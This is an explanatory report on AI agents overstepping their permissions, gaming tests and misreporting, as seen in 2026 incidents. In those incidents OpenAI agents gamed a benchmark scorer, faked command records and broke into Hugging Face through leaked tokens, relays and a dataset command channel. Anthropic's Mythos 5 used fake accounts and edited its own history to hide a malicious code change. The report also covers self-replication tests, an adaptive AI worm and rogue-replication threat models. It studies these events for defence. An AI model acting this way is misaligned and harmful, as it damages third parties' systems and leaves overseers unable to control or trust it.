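The assumption about delay is weaker. A person will soon abandon a session that takes a minute to respond, but an agent can wait as long as its task allows. In the simplified bound above, a delay long enough for 1,000 packets instead of ten would raise the number of packets the defender needs from about 4,800 to 40 million. An intrusion could easily be over before the defender had collected that many.

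An agent may also work without a connection through the relay. One agent can save a message in a shared document or code repository for another to collect hours later, and OpenAI's agents used a public dataset as a command channel in July 2026. A network monitor then records two separate visits to a popular service, with no shared timing pattern and perhaps very different amounts of data. The DNS results are the closest evidence on how well matching would work here, but they are probably too favourable because the two ends of those relays were running at the same time.

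The network's owner can still usually see which service a machine contacts, how often, when, and how much data goes each way. A database server that suddenly starts using a file-sharing site is worth investigating, as is a machine that checks the same page every few minutes all night. For relays without a live session, *Detecting Stepping Stones* proposes watching for a machine that has long been idle and starts sending data out just after accepting a connection from outside. Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, since backup programs and update checkers also run on schedules and at odd hours.

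If the service that holds the message keeps access logs, it may be able to see which account saved an item and which accounts or addresses later opened it, without inferring a link from timing. The network's owner has to rely on other clues. Mathews and colleagues recommend treating a traffic match as one clue among several, and give the example of a suspicious DNS channel followed by an SSH login from an unexpected address. A single organisation can connect these events if both appear in its own records, but otherwise someone has to combine alarms from several organisations.

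## What did OpenAI's agents do with other people's systems in 2026?

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing used other people's accounts, servers and websites to get things their tasks seemed to require. In July they broke into Hugging Face. By then, agents had been leaving one another messages inside one of OpenAI's own systems for two months.

OpenAI and Hugging Face have each published an account. Three outside researchers wrote a third, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), after working at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. All times below are in UTC.

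### A package store becomes a message board

Agents in OpenAI's research environment often had to install software, but OpenAI didn't want them contacting the public internet directly. It therefore ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package repository, to fetch and store software for them. Many agents shared one credential for it, and an agent could see files that another had left there. Artifactory also had an outside connection, which many of the agents' sandboxes lacked.

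The incidents began when agents were given tasks they could not complete as set. OpenAI reports that on 8 May an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive, which it could not access. It tried to get them through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there. Four days later, another agent was missing a file from a protein database. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

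Other agents found notes like this on 13 May and started writing their own, turning Artifactory, OpenAI's own package store, into a message board. The shared credential already allowed them to write files, so they didn't have to break into anything. By 26 May, agents had also used information from the board to help find a flaw that let them relay requests to the internet through Artifactory.

### The relay on Hugging Face in May

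Some training runs had limited web access through a cache that OpenAI controlled. On 26 May, agents using this cache were looking for a particular file on Hugging Face. They found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and used the tokens to write to the site. One agent then set up a small web proxy on Spaces, the Hugging Face service that hosts users' applications, to act as a relay.

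The agents wrote their first file to Hugging Face at 20:04 and deployed the proxy 45 minutes later, at 20:49. At 20:54 they used it to run a Google search for the missing file. By 21:08 they had worked through the first proxy to deploy a second from a different user's account. OpenAI doesn't explain why agents with some web access set up a relay, but the cache enforced rules on what they could reach, and a relay may have let them bypass those rules.

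OpenAI says it has no evidence that this relay was connected to the July break-in, and that the agents were doing unrelated research. Both episodes involved exposed tokens and Hugging Face's own hosting, but agents facing similar obstacles can arrive at the same solution separately. In July, for example, Wijk and colleagues found two agents that had apparently each invented personal mailboxes on the message board, about five hours apart.

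### Control of the repository in June

According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI began training a new experimental model on 11 June, with access to Artifactory and the messages already there. OpenAI had trained the model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it. The model later drove most of the July attack.

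By late June OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent software with a known vulnerability, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. On 26 June, agents taking the test gained administrator control of Artifactory. They created accounts for themselves and added software that let them run commands on it.

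The agents' activity overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline and started a clean copy without the old messages at 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI also removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the routes the agents had used to become administrators. Testing resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July an agent reached the public internet through Artifactory again.

Agents also found a new way to leave messages, by writing them in the names of folders. One agent had concluded that its task was impossible and asked the others for ideas. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Three hours after the board started, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages on it.

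### The July break-in

On 9 July the agents gained two outside bases. One was an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without requiring a login. The agents took control of it and used it to run code with open access to the internet. The other was an account at a storage service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". An agent found the account's credential in an archive of leaked text at 18:14, and agents were storing files in the account 45 minutes later.

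The next morning an agent found Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset on the site and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14 valid tokens, all with write access, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. Agents spent the rest of the day trying to open accounts and asking for access to private datasets. Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server, so the agents looked for other routes.

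Early on Saturday 11 July, the same agent uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to reveal some of its passwords and keys. At 16:07 another agent ran a command on one of Hugging Face's workers, the machines that process users' datasets. Agents then set up a public dataset as a command channel. Compromised workers checked it every five seconds for instructions and uploaded the results there, so the agents never had to connect to the workers directly.

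The agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 workers in all. They also connected the application on Modal to Hugging Face's private network and downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July they changed one repository and proposed adding the change to the main code. Nobody merged it, and no altered software reached users.

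Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them used the main board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the research model. The others ran with reduced safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sells.

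Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals of 7,677 for 11 July, 3,892 for 12 July and 1,130 for 13 July. Much of this decline happened because a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once around 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face's defences. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended the agents' runs, but don't know what it was.

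According to Hugging Face's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to hacking benchmarks. The agents also took credentials for Hugging Face's own databases, cloud services and internal messaging.

### Whose systems they used

| Intermediary | Whose it was | What it supplied | Trace it left |
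|---|---|---|---|
| Artifactory | OpenAI, running JFrog's software | Message board and relay to the internet | Messages in files and folder names, unexpected administrator accounts, heavy traffic |
| Exposed tokens, six in May and 14 in July | Hugging Face users | Permission to write to Hugging Face | Files and repositories the users had not created |
| Proxy applications, May | Created by the agents in users' accounts, hosted by Hugging Face | Relay | New applications making requests to other sites |
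| Application on Modal | An unidentified Modal customer | A machine to run code, with internet access | The agents' own logs |
| Account at "Organization 1" | A user of that service | Storage for credentials, attack files and results | The stored files |
| Web-testing, screenshot, paste and tunnelling services | Their operators, mostly unnamed | Fetching pages and passing data along | Requests, if the operators kept logs |
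| Public dataset, July | Controlled by the agents, hosted by Hugging Face | Command channel | Instructions and results, and regular checks by the workers |

Much of this required no break-in, because the tokens and the storage credential were already public and the agents used the web services as anyone could. OpenAI found no sign that the agents affected Organization 1 beyond the one account. Modal said that neither its platform nor the isolation between its customers had been breached.

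It took time to establish who had deployed the application on Modal. It carried the name of CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, which could suggest that the benchmark's developers were responsible. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face corrected its account on 30 July to say that an unknown third party had deployed the application. That third party had also added the opening the agents used, which isn't in the original CyberGym software.

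The agents' files were useful evidence. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face recovered logs from the application on Modal and matched them with its own records. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, examines more than 500 files that the agents had left in public repositories. Some of the material was encrypted, but Hugging Face read most of it.

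### Why the agents did it

All three investigations conclude that the agents were trying to cheat on the test, but they differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. Hugging Face inferred that they were looking for the solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that most were trying to find out how the test was scored.

The agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that a scorer would examine the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped Hugging Face held scoring code, or records of earlier attempts, that would show them how to get past this check. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

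Wijk and colleagues had an AI model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour on 11 July. Most had several motives:

- 97 wanted the scorer's code, information about it or direct access to it.
- 89 wanted a solution or a record of other agents' attempts.
- 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials more generally.
- 44 were exploring to see what they could find.
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

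Limited to one main motive per agent, the model chose the scorer for about 60 percent of agents and solutions or records for about 30 percent. The researchers had no time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives are hard to separate. The labels are still more direct evidence of motive than Hugging Face had, because it had to infer motives from the agents' actions.

Much of the pressure to cheat came from impossible tasks. OpenAI says its models have never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to end up on the board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden piece of software but received a reward after it broke into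 the place where the original was stored and copied it.

The agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged the problem but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack took part.

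A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and did not take part. Another asked the board whether it could use the hacked application on Modal to email a dataset's owner, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering. Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was happening, but none did.

The agents used other people's systems mainly to get access, but they also took detection into account. They often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face, usually because a check was blocking their next step. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents tried to hide from people.

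### The alerts and what people did about them

People or monitoring systems noticed something on at least five occasions:

- **Late May.** A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI describes no action in response. It let the evaluation run, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.
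- **27 June.** A security tool reported a port sweep, a systematic search for services that accept connections. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **4 and 5 July.** After the outage, responders discovered the agents' administrator account and the software they had added. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and reported the flaw to JFrog. It believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).
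- **By 13 July.** Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, using an AI model that sorts security alerts and looks for connections between them. It locked the agents out, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. Modal cut off access to the hacked application.
- **19 July.** At 12:03 OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual identity-related activity by accounts belonging to Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

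The June responders had already identified the two most important facts, that agents were communicating and that they were using Artifactory to move around the network. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or how much it mattered. OpenAI fixed a security flaw, but the agents still had impossible tasks, a tendency to look for help and another way to send messages. OpenAI now says that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and that its newer monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

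Hugging Face had less information to work with, and the attack came over a weekend. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company announced improvements including an alert that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked its attempts to analyse the attack records because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own machines. When it disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it still didn't know whose agents were responsible.

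OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The alert on 19 July came from a separate attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's systems. Some of them reused keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. In the five and a half hours between the alert and when people first acted to stop the test, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from an OpenAI store and took full control of one of the machines Artifactory ran on.

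While investigating this attack, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account. It asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory. OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn of its role if later agents had not attacked OpenAI too.

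### What the investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site. OpenAI limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the records they saw dated from 7 July or later. Its scope did not include the message boards in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems or the quality of the company's response. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not verify it. OpenAI is therefore the main source for the account of the May relay.

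For the July attack, they had much better evidence. OpenAI gave them around 1,300 records of agents' work, including the reasoning. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and traced 93 to the exact action that produced each one. From this and other checks, they estimate that their records include the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity. They reached this level only on their third visit, and OpenAI had estimated that the records from the first two covered about 30 percent.

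The three researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers caught several of the model's errors and expect that others remain. They could not rule out that it had misled them. The research model was not available for them to question.

The records are slightly unreliable. Agents had learned to make a record show one command while they ran another, to try to fool the scorer, and about 7 percent of the records contain such substitutions. Those the researchers found were all small, obvious tests, but a careful substitution would be harder to spot.

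OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues add that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, which influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their findings.

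### What has emerged since August

OpenAI has since reviewed its models' earlier activity and found other cases. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it says the Hugging Face attack remains the most severe it has found. By late September it had notified dozens of outside parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Its agents had bypassed access controls, used exposed credentials and posted unwanted material, which OpenAI calls "agent spam", on other people's sites.

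An update on 25 September added that agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services while using them. Some had posted users' images to hosting sites, and OpenAI had the images removed. A service used as a stepping stone can therefore end up holding data belonging to people unconnected to the task.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give them details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that it is working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faces it (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

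No court has yet tested the figure of 80, which may include incidents that affected no one outside OpenAI. The company's published summaries of the other cases don't name those affected, so outsiders can't yet compare OpenAI's account with the records of the services its agents used.

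## How able and how inclined are agents to acquire compute, credentials and footholds?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face partly because they were able to and partly because most of them chose to when they got stuck. Ability and inclination can vary separately between models. A model may be able to take over a server but refuse, or may try repeatedly and fail. Researchers measure ability by telling an agent to break in and counting its successes, and they measure inclination by giving it a different task and recording what it does when it meets an obstacle.

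### Copying a model onto someone else's server

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), published in May by the AI safety group Palisade Research, tested agents' ability directly. The researchers told agents to break into a server, find login details for it and set up a working AI model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

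The researchers had planted the weaknesses. Each target was a web application with one common, easily exploited flaw. It also held login details for the server it ran on, which real applications rarely do. There was no intrusion detection, and the prompt named the target, so no agent had to find one.

The Qwen models, which have published weights, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights and copied Qwen3.5-122B instead.

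| Model doing the work | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, ignoring refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

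Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 only nine months later. GPT-5.4's 33 percent success rate excludes the 46 runs in which it refused. Counting those, it succeeded in 15 percent of runs. Excluding refusals makes sense when measuring ability, but the lower figure is closer to what someone would get by simply asking.

Breaking in was often easier than getting a copy to work on the target. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 runs it didn't refuse, but left a working copy in only six. In 20 of the other 31, the copied model started up but never answered. Opus 4.6 improved mostly at getting the copy to work, which is routine system administration. Developers want their models to be good at that, so models will probably keep getting better at this step even if nobody trains them to hack.

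The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, configured each so that the target's name led to the next machine, and gave one prompt to an agent running Qwen3.6-27B on the first. The agent broke into the second machine, installed a copy of itself and started it with the same prompt. The copies then did the same to the third and fourth machines. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. This single demonstration doesn't establish how often a chain would succeed. In repeated tests on a closed network, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 percent of first steps, 9 percent of second steps and 6 percent of third steps, again excluding refusals.

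Even low success rates could be enough for copies to multiply. A copy that tries *n* suitable targets and succeeds with probability *q* leaves *n* × *q* new copies on average, and the total grows when that number is above 1. For the total to grow, each copy would need to try four targets at a 33 percent success rate and 17 at 6 percent. A suitable target must have both a usable flaw and hardware that can run the model. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

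The agents left many traces, but all of them can look like ordinary machine-learning work. Copying the larger Qwen model moved about 119 gigabytes, and the target then ran a new model-serving program and showed unusual activity on its graphics processors. In some runs the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead, so the largest transfer came from a popular public site. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while Air and colleagues cite a 2024 Mandiant report that found companies took a median of ten days to detect an intruder.

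### A worm that runs on the machines it takes over

A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws those attacks exploit stops the worm. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm that uses an AI model with published weights to work out an attack for each machine it meets.

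The worm gets its computing power from its victims by running the model on infected machines that have a suitable graphics processor. Machines too weak to run it send their queries to one that can, and give the worm more places to attack from. No outside company serves the model, so there is no account to close, and the worm has no central server whose removal would stop it.

The researchers tested the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices, all with common weaknesses planted in them. Each run lasted seven days with no human involvement. On average, the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. (The paper also says it exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 percent. The higher figure seems to be a share of the 31.3 vulnerabilities the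 worm identified.) The longest line of copies reached seven generations.

Three of the flaws the worm exploited became public only after its model's training cutoff. The worm read the published advisories while running and worked from those. Patching still closes each hole, but an organisation that takes months to install updates would be exposed to attacks that nobody had to write in advance.

Guan and colleagues withheld much of the worm's design. They also left out features that would have made it harder to detect, so it did not hide its traffic. A printer that repeatedly contacts a graphics server would look odd to anyone who monitors connections inside the network, though few organisations may be looking for that.

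### Overstepping on ordinary office tasks

In both of these studies, people had built or instructed the agents to spread. The security company Irregular gave agents routine jobs at a simulated company instead. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes three of them:

- **Research.** One agent had to fetch a document from the company's internal wiki but didn't have permission to read it. The agent in charge would not accept this as a reason to stop. The first agent then found a secret key in the wiki's source code and used it to pose as an administrator.
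- **Backups.** An agent had to download a file that, unknown to it, was malware. When security software blocked the download, the agent found an administrator's password in a script and used it to switch the software off.
- **Social media.** A malicious user asked two agents for a post containing login details. A filter blocked the first attempt. One agent persuaded the other to continue, and they hid the password in the text.

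The first two cases are better evidence of inclination than the third, where a person had asked for the secret. None of the prompts mentioned hacking, but they included encouragement such as "analyze it and find a way to proceed". Irregular considers such wording standard. It is also easy to change, and telling agents to stop and report when they are denied access would be a sensible first measure.

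Irregular says that agents overstepped in "a meaningful fraction of runs", but its summary doesn't give rates or name the models, so the experiments can show that this happens but not how often. The agents needed no outside stepping stone because the credentials were in files they could read. The employer would also have held all the evidence, such as an administrator session that started without anyone logging in, or a security program that an automated account had disabled.

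### Two tests that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that went beyond the exercise in ten runs. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were affected.

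AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In several runs, an error in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. However, Mythos 5 overstepped in some runs without this error.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, which it treated as a route into the simulated network. It created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

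This was a clearer attempt to deceive people than anything Wijk and colleagues found in the Hugging Face case. Another part of the episode resembled the message boards in that case. An agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network of relays that hides where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around network restrictions on GitHub. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

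Anthropic has also investigated four break-ins during its own hacking evaluations, again with the cyber safeguards off. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open. In one of these evaluations, Mythos 5 set out to publish a software package on PyPI, the public repository for the Python programming language. It needed an account there, which required an email address, and it thought it needed a phone number to get one. To buy a phone number, it tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service, opened the account and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database.

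The two incidents relied on ordinary services, and most of the owners could have had some record of the preparation.

| Service | What Mythos 5 used it for | Trace available there |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Fake identities, a malicious code change, messages to other agents | Public accounts, comments and edits |
| Tor | Relay around network restrictions | Unusual traffic leaving AISI's test machine |
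| File-transfer service | Sending files to real people | The messages and files |
| Free email service | An address for opening a PyPI account | A new mailbox |
| PyPI | Distributing a malicious package | Three versions from a new account |
| Security company's database | Access with leaked credentials | Use of the credentials, if the company logged it |

### How often models overstep, and what stops them

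Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer it was targeting was a simulated character. If it had good reason to think so, the attack would be closer to a mistake than to disregard for real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this at AISI, which replayed the incident from just before the agent submitted its code. A simulator produced the responses, so nothing reached the internet.

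The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. When they asked it separately, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person. A section telling it not to attack worked much better, but Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Its reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. These errors all favoured continuing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it comes from training that rewards finished tasks, but they had little information about the training. Anthropic looked for a single cause in its own training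 and didn't find one.

The researchers then placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 tried in 1 percent or less, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried.

GPT-5.5's zero is not very reassuring, because when the model stopped, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 also stopped mainly for this reason. The other five mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A model that stops only because it can't open an account may continue once it can, so greater ability alone could lead to more attacks.

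The low rates for newer Claude models are also hard to interpret, because these models suspected that the exercise was a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which considered this in only 2 percent of runs. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its attacks may be weaker evidence of what it would do to real people.

Anthropic's own simulation gave much higher figures for two of the same models. It recreated the PyPI case with a task that could only be solved outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The two tests counted different actions, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But the gap between 1 and 30 percent is too large for any single figure to describe how inclined a model is to overstep. That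 inclination depends heavily on whether the task can be solved within the permitted scope.

### Copies that nobody controls

In 2024, METR described a "rogue replication" scenario, in which AI agents could become a lasting problem without any person directing them. First, a capable model gets beyond its developer's control. Agents running on it then obtain money and computing power, use these to run more copies, and spread out enough to survive attempts to shut them down. Eventually there are enough of them to do serious harm. METR found no decisive barrier to this, but gave the scenario lower priority than other risks.

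That ranking is defensible. A model would probably be useful to criminals before it could do all this unaided, since a person could help it with the difficult steps.

Researchers first tested the steps separately. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 201 tasks covering obtaining resources, copying weights out, setting up copies and keeping them running. In 15 of the 20 task groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Palisade's study then combined breaking in and copying in one run, though the agent could already read the weights at the start.

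The evidence that agents can obtain money is the weakest. Mythos 5 failed to get the small sum it needed for a phone number. But the Palisade agents and the worm needed no money because they took over machines instead of renting them, so lack of money may be less of a barrier than it appears. Agents' ability to survive a shutdown is also largely untested, because no one was defending Palisade's targets and the worm's designers deliberately made the worm easy to find.

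There is little sign that agents try to copy themselves for its own sake. In the break-ins of 2026, the agents were trying to finish a task. Air and colleagues note that success on AISI's replication tests had risen from 5 to 60 percent in two years, but that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations by the end of 2025. Other researchers have prompted such attempts under special conditions. In one experiment, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, after training on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests.

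Companies have meanwhile given replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic once treated replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but downgraded it in 2024 and removed it from those triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't hold up a model's release.

A 2026 threat matrix for loss of control adapts the format of MITRE ATT&CK for defenders and treats the agent as an untrustworthy insider. Its six stages are discovery, evading defences, acquiring resources, copying out weights or data, replication and persistence. It lists countermeasures for each technique, along with a rating of how fully agents have demonstrated it. For example, finding credentials has the highest rating, while taking over poorly secured machines is rated as partially demonstrated.

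The matrix rates repeated self-copying as only theoretical, which is too low given Palisade's chain. Many of its ratings rely on tests more than a year old. The order of its stages is more useful than the ratings. In ATT&CK, an outside intruder gathers resources before entering the victim's network, but an agent starts inside its operator's systems, so its search for credentials can show up in the operator's logs before the agent reaches anyone else's machines.

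### The sceptics' case

Because Palisade planted flaws in its test systems, its percentages are weak evidence of how agents would fare against well-defended companies, as Air and colleagues acknowledge. But the incidents at Hugging Face and on PyPI involved real systems that no researcher had weakened for a test, and together they leave little doubt that agents can get into real organisations. Neither incident involved setting up a working model on a stolen machine, so that half of Palisade's result still rests on laboratory tests.

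A related objection is that test networks are often flat, meaning an intruder on one machine can reach most of the others directly. Many companies divide their networks to prevent this, and Guan and colleagues recommend doing so to slow a worm like theirs. More complicated simulations give some idea of how agents handle longer attacks. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on attacks with many steps. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, a newer version of that model completed one of AISI's two simulated networks in six of ten attempts about a month later. It completed the other, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. The model still failed often, but a longer route no longer reliably keeps an agent out.

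Sceptics also point out that these agents are noisy. They scan networks, move very large files and leave accounts and messages in public view. This is true of almost every case here, and it helps defenders who are watching. But at AISI, a laboratory with its own security team, the activity went on for about three days before an alert. Small projects and individual account holders may have nobody watching.

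Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using agents to automate known techniques than about agents acting on their own. For everyday use, the evidence mostly supports them. The serious break-ins that agents began on their own happened while companies or AISI were testing or training models, usually with safeguards reduced or off. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on Fable 5, a model it sells, would have blocked the three of its own incidents that it studied in depth. But Irregular mentions a case from ordinary work in February 2026, in which a coding agent that couldn't get permission to stop a web server found another way to gain full control of the machine.

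The two dangers also overlap. A person would have to release a worm like the one Guan and colleagues built, but it could then keep spreading on other people's computers without that person's help.

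## What can the company serving the model see?

An agent running on Claude or GPT contacts an AI company at every step, while a worm that carries its own model never has to. If the agent has just listed the files on a server, its next request to the company includes that list. The company can't see the traffic between the agent's machine and the server, but it can often read what the server sent back.

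The provider also has the model's answers, its requests to use tools and any reasoning it writes before acting. Customers may see less. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Claude's users receive only a summary of its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training a rival model. The provider keeps the usual records of an online business as well, such as email addresses, payment cards, network addresses and the hours when a customer is active.

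A hosting company in a chain of stepping stones knows that someone has rented a server. The model provider is unusual in that it may have the request explaining what the server is for.

### How providers check what they receive

The quickest check is a classifier, which scores a request or an answer and can block it immediately. OpenAI uses classifiers to stop dangerous hacking requests before they reach its models. Anthropic blocks certain requests to its most capable models, such as those for ransomware (Guru, Moix and Klein, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, 2026). A classifier works best when a single request is clearly malicious. It has more trouble with requests to scan a network or test a password, because security staff routinely do both as part of their jobs.

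A provider can also review an agent's actions before they happen. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an optional mode called auto-review. When an action needs extra permission, a second model examines it first and either blocks it or asks the user to confirm. This helps an honest customer whose agent is about to overstep, but a customer who is directing the attack will confirm the action when asked.

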